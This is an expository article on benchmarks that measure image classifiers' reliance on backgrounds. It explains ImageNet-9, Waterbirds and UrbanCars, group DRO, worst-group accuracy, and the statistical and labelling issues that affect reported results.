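# Benchmarks for background shortcuts in image classification: Waterbirds, UrbanCars, NICO, MetaCoCo and Spawrious

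## What a background shortcut is and how a dataset can expose one

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers train it by giving a learning algorithm many labelled images, and the algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its labels mostly match the given ones. If the cows in these training images nearly always stand on grass, the program can label most of them correctly by responding to the grass. Relying on the background in this way is called a background shortcut, and it fails when a cow appears somewhere without grass. Waterbirds, UrbanCars, NICO, MetaCoCo and Spawrious are among the datasets researchers have built to measure how much classifiers depend on such shortcuts.

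Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For a third cow, also by the sea, the closest label was "mammal".

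The main experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence than the three photographs. It uses images from camera traps, which stay in one spot in the wild and take a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background at each location hardly changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on animals at ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it both there and at nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at the new locations was still more than double. The background therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

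People take most training images. They photograph cows where they come across them and post the pictures that look right, so cows become correlated with certain backgrounds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates two sources of such correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how the images were collected, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and on none of the others. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, had already complained that some image collections meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves".

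Objects in photographs also tend to appear with particular other objects. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, and corrected for how common each word is. They then pasted a small picture of another object into ordinary photographs and tested how accurately CLIP, a model that matches images to text, named the main object. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the pairs with the lowest corrected counts than for those with the highest, even though the main object was the same kind of thing in both cases and only the pasted object differed.

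### Why training does not single out the object

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$. The training images are a sample from a training distribution, which gives the probability of every image–label pair that the collection process could produce. The images used for testing come from a test distribution, which may or may not be the same one. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images:

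$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The formula doesn't refer to objects, so the classifier can lower its average loss by using any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label. If grass predicts "cow" as well as the cow itself does, relying on either one reduces the loss equally.

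A spurious attribute is a property of the image, here the background, that correlates with the label in training but does not define it. Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to sort pictures by habitat, the background is not spurious. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails once a correlation in those data no longer holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy example. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures with stars only in the top right or bottom left corner and moons only in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training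 pictures equally well (shape, position and number of white pixels), and testing on pictures with the old layout could not have shown which one the network had learned.

Real data are seldom that clean, which is where groups come in. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute, so two animals on two backgrounds make four groups. Combinations that go against the usual pairing are rare in training and form the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

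$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x_i) = y_i\}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$ and the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 images of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The correlation strength, which is the share of a class that has its usual background, is 95%. A classifier that checks only for grass gets 1,900 of the 2,000 images right. A classifier that looks only at the animal and gets one image in twenty wrong, whatever the background, also scores 95%. The two would have the same overall accuracy on a test set with the same mix of animals and backgrounds. They differ in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of animal and background a classifier handles worst.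 It is 0% for the classifier that checks for grass and 95% for the one that looks at the animal.

Trained networks still rely on the background, even though ERM ought to favour the animal in this example. A classifier that identified the animal perfectly would score 100% in training, and the grass rule only 95%. One older explanation for this reliance is that animals are sometimes blurred or half hidden, so the background adds information that the most accurate classifier would use. Another is simplicity bias. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the parameters, tends to find easy patterns first, and a green field is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

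Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set up tasks in which neither explanation applies. In one, a simple linear classifier sorts handwritten digits into two classes. The digits alone are enough to separate the classes perfectly, but the classifier also receives one extra number, which stands in for a background colour and matches the class only some of the time. The more often the colour matched the class in training, the worse the classifier did on a test set with the colours reversed.

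They trace the failure to two imbalances in the data. First, separating many images by shape takes larger weights than separating a few, so a classifier that keeps its weights small can sort most images by background and use a little shape information to fix the exceptions. Second, gradient descent learns to use the correlated background early and takes very long to stop using it. According to the 2024 survey, large networks can also memorise the few exceptions one by one and learn little about the object from them.

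### ImageNet-9: the same object on another background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of background reliance using natural photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web images, into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. ImageNet includes hand-drawn boxes around many objects. The researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace each object's outline, then removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. To remove an object from its background, they took a strip of scenery from outside the box and tiled it over the picture. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might have learned which objects usually appear in a scene and restored them, for example by adding an insect to a flower.

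They then recombined the parts. In the test set "mixed-same", each object sits on a background from another image of its own class. In "mixed-rand", the background comes from a class picked at random, so it carries no information about the label. The background gap, as they call it, is the accuracy on mixed-same minus the accuracy on mixed-rand. It measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when the background no longer indicates the right class and nothing else changes.

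Comparing mixed-rand with the original photographs instead would have been misleading, as the results for ResNet-50, a standard network, show. Xiao and colleagues tested one copy trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine classes.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Mixed-same | Mixed-rand | Background gap | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
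| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

The model trained on all of ImageNet is 14 points less accurate on mixed-same than on the original photographs, even though every background in mixed-same still belongs to the right class. Rough edges and the pasting itself probably cause much of that loss. Comparing the originals with mixed-rand would therefore give a background effect of 20 points, instead of the 6 points found by comparing mixed-same with mixed-rand.

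Across the architectures tested, the gap was 6–14 points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for those trained on the nine classes. No one fully understands why the broader training helps. Finer class labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and a larger training set hardly changed it.

In the paper, classifiers trained only on backgrounds reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. But the size of the patch covering the object leaks a little information about it. A classifier trained only on cut-out objects, which had never seen a background, still scored 23% on the background-only test. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class. This figure comes from a search for the worst case, so it is a poor guide to typical photographs.

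Breaking the correlation between background and class in the training images removed most of the model's dependence on backgrounds, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on mixed-rand pictures scored 71.5% on the mixed-rand test, against 53.6% for one trained on the original photographs. It scored lower on the original test, 73.2% against 86.0%.

The test is still in use. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, treat it as a standard measure of background bias, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs mixed-same and mixed-rand images of the same cut-out object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the two conditions with a graded scale. They placed objects on 1,137 backgrounds, ordered by how far the background's original class is from the object's own. In all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell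 as that distance grew, by roughly 9–19 points from one end of the scale to the other. They derived this scale from image classifiers, and the curve looked different when they measured distance with WordNet, a database of word meanings. Accuracy therefore falls when a background is distant by the classifiers' measure, even though it may not look out of place to a person.

Neither study sets the strength of the correlation in the original training photographs. How often dogs appear on lawns in ImageNet, for example, depends on the photographs collected from the web. To measure how a classifier responds to a correlation of known strength, researchers must build the training set too.

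### Three ways to break the correlation

A test set can differ from the training data by changing how often known combinations of object and background occur, reversing the pairing, or introducing backgrounds that never occurred in training. For the cows and camels, the table shows how much this choice affects the overall accuracy of a rule that answers "cow" when there is grass and "camel" when there is none. It also gives the share of cows on each background. The shares for camels are mirrored, except in the snow test set, where both animals stand on snow.

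| Test set | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Cows on snow | Accuracy of the grass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 95% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| New frequencies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reversed pairing | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| New background | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% (every answer is "camel") |

A change of frequencies is what Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, call subpopulation shift. The groups stay as they were and only their weights $q_g$ move, so the average accuracy on the test set is

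$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g q_g \cdot \text{accuracy}_g .$$

However the same groups are weighted, their average accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. This is the best argument for reporting worst-group accuracy.

Full reversal is the extreme case of reweighting as long as the training data include at least a few cows on sand. If they include none, the test uses a combination that is absent from the training data, although cows and sand each appear there separately. The training images then provide no evidence that grass and cows are separate things.

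Snow appears in none of the training groups. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) call this unseen data shift in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*: for some value $v$ of the attribute $a$, $p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0$. A poor score on snow images is also harder to interpret. The classifier may have relied on grass, or snow may look unlike anything it has processed. The cropped camera-trap images had the same ambiguity.

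Other papers classify these changes differently. Wiles and colleagues also distinguish a correlation that vanishes at test time from an attribute value that is rare in training. They have no case where the correlation is reversed, because their test sets contain all combinations equally often. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use two categories, correlation shift and diversity shift. In diversity shift, some features appear in only the training or only the test distribution. They place NICO under correlation shift and the camera traps under diversity shift. Under any of these schemes, success on one kind of change is weak evidence of success on another. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and found that no method was best throughout. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, most of the specialised training methods beat ERM on at most one of the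 two kinds of shift.

All of these tests need pictures of objects in unusual settings, which are rare in ordinary photo collections. Waterbirds and UrbanCars consist of cut-out objects pasted onto chosen backgrounds. This allows exact control of the correlation strength but introduces the kind of pasting effects that mixed-same controls for. NICO and MetaCoCo contain web photographs sorted by object and context, so the images are real but the combinations are limited to what people have photographed and posted. For Spawrious, a text-to-image model generates each picture from a written prompt, so any breed of dog can appear in any scene, provided that the model follows the prompt.

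## Waterbirds: birds cut out and pasted onto land or water

Sagawa and colleagues built both the training and test images for Waterbirds so that they could control how strongly bird type correlated with background. They took the birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labeled with its species and comes with a mask marking the bird's pixels. The backgrounds came from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

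They first sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Kingfishers are landbirds because the classes follow this list rather than the birds' habits. They then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a background. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

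The test set uses photographs from CUB's own test set, and the validation set uses a random fifth of CUB's training photographs. In both sets, half of each class is on land and half on water. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the size of every group.

| Split | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
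| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

The balanced test set allows more precise estimates of accuracy on the rare groups. If 95% of its waterbirds were on water, as in the training set, it would contain about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. Later methods tested on Waterbirds, such as *Just Train Twice* (2021), generally use the same splits.

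### Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds

The training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, a ratio of 3.3 to 1, because CUB covers many more species of landbird. A classifier can therefore do badly on waterbirds even if it ignores backgrounds, because "landbird" is more likely to be the correct guess.

The two effects multiply. Each background is 19 times as common with its usual class as with the other (95% against 5%). On a land background, the odds that the bird is a landbird are therefore 3.3 × 19, or about 62 to 1 (3,498 images against 56). On a water background, the surplus of landbirds reduces the odds of a waterbird to 19 ÷ 3.3, or about 5.7 to 1. A land background therefore predicts a landbird much more reliably than a water background predicts a waterbird, even though the correlation is 95% in both classes.

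Worst-group accuracy can't separate these effects. A classifier that always answers "landbird" scores 0% on it, and so does one that looks only at the background. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water helps, because a preference for "landbird" lowers both, while reliance on the background lowers the first and raises the second. A table that reports only average and worst-group accuracy doesn't allow this comparison. The code that Sagawa and colleagues released can also generate versions of Waterbirds with other group sizes, so researchers could make the classes equal in size and keep the correlation between bird and background.

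### Why the average is reweighted

A plain average over the balanced test set would give landbirds on water a weight of 39%, although they make up only 4% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues wanted the average to show in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, so they weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. The weights are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 3.8% for landbirds on water, 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 22.0% for waterbirds on water.

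The choice of weights changes the average a lot. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of birds on their usual background, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its reweighted average is 97.8%, and its plain average over the test images is 87.3%. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both weight the groups the same way.

*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same procedure but gives a different reason, that small minority groups create uncertainty. The balanced split reduces that uncertainty, whereas reweighting only makes the average meaningful again and doesn't change the accuracy of any group.

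A classifier that misclassified every waterbird on land, the smallest group, would lose only 1.2 points on the reweighted average. ERM also gives this group little weight, because only 56 of the 4,795 training images belong to it.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test an alternative to ERM called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. They wanted a classifier with a low loss on any test set that mixes the four groups, whatever the proportions. As with accuracy, no mixture can be worse than the worst group on its own, so the objective becomes

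$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Training needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to know the background of each one. The finished classifier gets only the image.

Finding the worst group anew at every step and training on it alone would be the obvious algorithm. An earlier version of group DRO did roughly that, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs shifts attention between groups gradually. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats these steps:

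1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for every group, and then pick a training image from that group.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights can change.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the parameters $\theta$ by one step of gradient descent on that image's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight $q_g$.

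If all four weights are 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1 and the loss is 2, the chosen group's weight rises to about 0.29 and the others fall to about 0.24. A group whose losses stay high gains weight until the classifier improves on it. In practice, each step uses a small batch of images instead of one. The procedure's running time differs from that of ordinary gradient descent by less than 5%.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, the excess worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works on Waterbirds is experimental.

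Upweighting is a simpler remedy that uses fixed group weights so that the classifier sees images from all four groups equally often. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Such weights may not exist when the loss is not convex. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a loss on two data points for which group DRO's solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst loss of 1.0.

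### A network that fits everything leaves nothing to optimise

Modern image networks have enough parameters to label every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once a network does so with a loss near zero, ERM and group DRO have almost nothing left to disagree about. Each group contributes to the average loss in proportion to its size, so the worst-group loss on the training set obeys

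$$L_{\text{worst}} \le \frac{n}{n_{\min}}\, L_{\text{average}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest group. For Waterbirds the factor is 4,795 ÷ 56, or about 86. When the average loss falls towards zero, the worst-group loss has to follow, and the parameters that satisfy ERM are close to optimal for group DRO too.

Neither objective then measures how well the network will classify new images of waterbirds in forests. A network can score perfectly in training by learning what a waterbird looks like, or by learning the background rule and memorising the 56 exceptions. These two solutions differ in their generalisation gap, the drop in accuracy from training images to new ones, which can be small for one group and very large for another.

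Sagawa and colleagues therefore made it harder for the network to fit every training example. One way was to strengthen the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. Another way was early stopping, with one pass through the data instead of 300. All their networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on other images.

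| Training | Worst-group accuracy in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| ERM, one pass | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 74.2% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

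The strong penalty makes ERM worse. The network can no longer fit every training image, and ERM concentrates the errors in the group where they raise the average loss least. The 35.7% in the table means that the network classifies 20 of the 56 training waterbirds on land correctly. Getting the other 36 wrong lowers average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so a low average loss can't make up for errors in a small group. Under the strong penalty, it reaches 97.5% accuracy on the worst training group and keeps most of that accuracy on new images.

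One result fits the explanation less well. At the usual settings, both methods label all the training images correctly, and Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO then brings no improvement. That holds for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits on which both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, a difference they don't examine. The two methods may end up with different networks even though both fit the training set, because the loss never reaches exactly zero and group DRO gives the rare groups more weight during training.

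### Allowing for small groups

Under the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy still fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Low training loss on 56 images is a poorer guide to new images than low training loss on 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

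They chose the constant $C$ on the validation set, where 2 worked best. At that value, the extra term is about 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the two groups count as equal when the training loss on the waterbirds is about 0.23 lower. $C = 4$ was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. Finally, Sagawa and colleagues searched more widely over the penalty strength, the stopping point and, for group DRO only, the value of $C$. They kept the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

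| Best network from the search | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Upweighting, which is much simpler than group DRO, achieves most of the same improvement over ERM. Group DRO also had more settings to choose from. ERM and upweighting could each use three penalty strengths, while group DRO had eight options, because it could use either of the two weaker penalties or combine the strongest with any of six values of $C$.

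The choice between group DRO and ERM depends on where people will use the classifier. On images with the same mix of groups as the training set, group DRO's classifier makes 6.5 errors per hundred, more than twice ERM's 3.0. But its accuracy should stay at about 91% or higher on any mix of these groups, while ERM's could drop to 64%.

### How large a difference has to be

Worst-group accuracy comes from a single group, so that group's size limits its precision. If a classifier has a true accuracy $p$ on a group, its score on a random sample of $n$ images from that group has a standard error of

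$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For waterbirds on land, $n$ is 642, so the standard error is 1.9 points at 60% accuracy and 1.1 at 91.4%. Sagawa and colleagues report the same kind of standard error with their search results, and the values match a group of 642. A rough 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either way, which gives 89–94% for their best result.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to the main comparisons and assumes that the worst group has 642 images in each.

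| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| ERM and group DRO, usual settings (60.0%, 76.9%) | 16.9 points | 2.6 |
| Group DRO, usual settings and strong penalty (76.9%, 84.6%) | 7.7 points | 2.2 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and one pass (84.6%, 86.0%) | 1.4 points | 2.0 |
| Group DRO without and with adjustment (84.6%, 90.5%) | 5.9 points | 1.8 |
| Adjusted group DRO before and after the search (90.5%, 91.4%) | 0.9 points | 1.6 |
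| Upweighting and group DRO after the search (88.0%, 91.4%) | 3.4 points | 1.7 |

Group DRO, the strong penalty and the adjustment each improve the score by more than three standard errors. The gain from the wider search could easily be chance, and the lead over upweighting is borderline. For scores near 90%, a difference of less than about 3.3 points could plausibly be sampling error.

This calculation is somewhat too strict when both classifiers are tested on the same images, because a bird that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison, which counts the images that only one of the two gets right, can detect smaller differences, but it needs the individual answers, which can't be recovered from two published percentages. The measure itself is also slightly biased, because when several groups have nearly the same true accuracy, the lowest measured score tends to be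 lower than the true minimum.

Repeating the training doesn't remove sampling error. Chakraborty and colleagues report 92.5 ± 0.1% for their own method and 91.7 ± 0.2% for a rival, each over five runs. Those margins measure only the variation between runs on the same 642 birds. A new sample of birds would typically move either score by about one percentage point.

Differences in training can change results by much more than either kind of error. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 trained with plain ERM, while Chakraborty and colleagues got 76.8% with the same architecture and method. Chakraborty and colleagues used smaller batches, a higher initial learning rate and 100 passes instead of 300, and kept the version with the best average accuracy on the validation set. The difference of almost 17 points is as large as the one between ERM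 and group DRO at the usual settings in the original paper. A new method's lead over ERM therefore means little unless the same researchers trained both with comparable care. The balanced validation set also helps any method that uses it, because it makes accuracy on the rare groups easier to measure when choosing a model.

### Defects in the images

Every Waterbirds image is a composite, including those that show a bird on its usual background. The hard outlines and mismatched lighting therefore occur in all four groups and can't by themselves explain why accuracy is so much lower in one of them. However, some masks may be slightly too wide and keep a rim of the original scenery, which around a gull will often be sea or sky. A classifier could use this rim to recognise waterbirds on any background, and its worst-group accuracy would then overstate how well it recognises the birds themselves.

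Results from unaltered photographs suggest that background reliance doesn't depend on pasting. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge whether water was visible in each of the original CUB pictures. They then edited another model's parameters to correct 500 of its wrong answers about whether a bird was a land or water bird. The usual correlation was reversed in these 500 pictures, with 190 of the 208 waterbirds on land. After the edits, the model was right about 80.6% of other waterbirds on land but only 60.9% of those on water. Each group contains only about a hundred pictures, but the 20-point gap is still more than three standard errors.

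All the land in Waterbirds is forest, and the same four kinds of scene appear in training and test. Only the frequency with which birds and backgrounds go together changes, so a classifier could score well on the test and still fail on a mallard in a city park.

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found that some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so after pasting, an image labelled "landbird" could contain both a landbird and a waterbird. They removed such images by hand. Chakraborty and colleagues show that some of the images their classifier got wrong have the same problem, with people or other birds in the scene besides the pasted bird.

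### Three landbirds in the wrong class

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found landbirds labelled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names. The error probably came from a program that looked for terns by searching the names for "tern". Wang and colleagues published a list of labels for all 200 CUB species that marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three live on land, but such a search would match the "tern" in "Eastern" and "Western". Wang and colleagues don't say where their labels come from, so their list alone can't show that Waterbirds has the same error.

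The group sizes provide a check. The training and validation sets together have 5,994 images of 200 species, or about 30 per species. By the published definition, 43 of CUB's species are waterbirds, which would make about 1,290 images. The three extra species would bring the totals to 46 species and about 1,380 images. The two sets contain 1,379 waterbird images, so the search for "tern" is very likely the cause.

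The error affects about 1.5% of the training images, too few to make the background more predictive of the label than the bird. It matters more in the waterbird groups, because the three species make up roughly 7% of the waterbirds in the test set. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% there, and the best results on Waterbirds are already close to that figure. A network trained on the dataset can exceed it by learning from the wrong labels that meadowlarks count as waterbirds. But the limit does apply to a model that learned about birds elsewhere, because its correct answers for these species are marked wrong.

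CUB itself has some labeling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version that leaves out 119 photographs, or 1% of the collection, because their true species isn't among the 200. Many such errors probably involve two similar birds in the same Waterbirds class, so the Waterbirds label would still be correct.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues offer their cleaned dataset in their code repository, *Masktune*. On it, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% and group DRO 89.3%, a gap of 8.5 points, compared with almost 28 in the original search. They credit the cleaning with raising ERM's accuracy from 60%. That comparison is weak because the 60% is Sagawa and colleagues' published figure, not one they obtained by training on the uncorrected images themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues got 76.8% from ERM without any cleaning, so the corrections may account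 for only a few of the 21 points.

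## UrbanCars: a background and a second object that both give away the label

Waterbirds has only one spurious attribute, the background, so it can't show whether a training method that weakens a classifier's reliance on the background makes it rely more on something else in the image. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and in most training images the background and a second object next to the car both indicate the correct label.

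### How the images fit together

The cars come from Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models. Sedans, hatchbacks, coupés and convertibles count as urban cars, and pickup trucks, vans and SUVs count as country cars. Li and colleagues cut out each car with MaskFormer, a network that outlines objects, and discarded cut-outs that still contained a person.

The backgrounds come from Places, as in Waterbirds. Alleys, crosswalks, downtown streets, gas stations, garages and driveways are urban, while forest, field and desert roads are country. The second object comes from LVIS, a collection of photographs with an outline around each object. Fire hydrants, stop signs, street signs, parking meters and traffic lights are urban, and cows, horses and sheep are country.

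In every image, the car sits in the centre, in a square box half as wide as the image, and the second object sits to its right in a box a quarter as wide. Li and colleagues left out any background in which MaskFormer found people, cars or objects like those they planned to paste in. This avoids a defect of Waterbirds, where some backgrounds already had birds in them.

At least one car model is oddly classified. The Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible counts as a country car, although the coupé version counts as an urban one. The convertible is one of nearly 70 country models, so its label can't change the results much.

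The Places project doesn't own the copyright to its photographs, so Li and colleagues released the code that makes UrbanCars instead of the images. Each research team has to build its own copy, and the copies can differ slightly.

### Eight groups, two of them almost empty

Two kinds of car, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups. Write $y$ for the car's class, $b$ for the background and $o$ for the second object, each either urban or country. The correlation strength is 95% for both cues, and within each class the two are independent:

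$$P(b, o \mid y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(o \mid y), \qquad P(b = y \mid y) = P(o = y \mid y) = 0.95$$

An urban car therefore has both usual cues with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The training set has 4,000 images of each class, and the test set has 500.

| Background | Second object | Share of each class in training | Training images per class | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 3,610 | 125 |
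| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 190 | 125 |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 190 | 125 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 10 | 125 |

The two classes are the same size, so a classifier gains nothing by favoring one of them, unlike in Waterbirds. But an urban background alone makes an urban car 19 times as likely as a country car. If the second object is also urban, the odds rise to 361 to 1. If it is a cow instead, the two cues cancel out and only the car itself indicates the class.

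### Three gaps in place of one minimum

With two cues, the worst group is nearly always one in which both are unusual. Its accuracy shows that a classifier relies on shortcuts, but not which ones. Li and colleagues therefore report how far accuracy falls when one cue or both are unusual. Let $A_{\text{none}}$, $A_{\text{bg}}$, $A_{\text{obj}}$ and $A_{\text{both}}$ be the test accuracies with no unusual cue, an unusual background only, an unusual object only and both, each averaged over the two classes. In-distribution accuracy weights them by their shares of the training data:

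$$A_{\text{ID}} = 0.9025\,A_{\text{none}} + 0.0475\,A_{\text{bg}} + 0.0475\,A_{\text{obj}} + 0.0025\,A_{\text{both}}$$

The three gaps are differences from this average:

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{bg}} - A_{\text{ID}}$$

$$\text{object gap} = A_{\text{obj}} - A_{\text{ID}}$$

$$\text{combined gap} = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{ID}}$$

A negative gap is a loss of accuracy, and zero is ideal. Four made-up classifiers show what the gaps add.

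| The classifier relies on | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The background | 95% | −95 | +5 | −95 | 0% |
| The second object | 95% | +5 | −95 | −95 | 0% |
| Both, guessing when they disagree | 95% | −45 | −45 | −95 | 0% |
| The car, with 5% errors in every group | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy is the same for the first three classifiers. It would therefore not change if a method made a classifier rely on the second object instead of the background, even though the method had replaced one shortcut with another.

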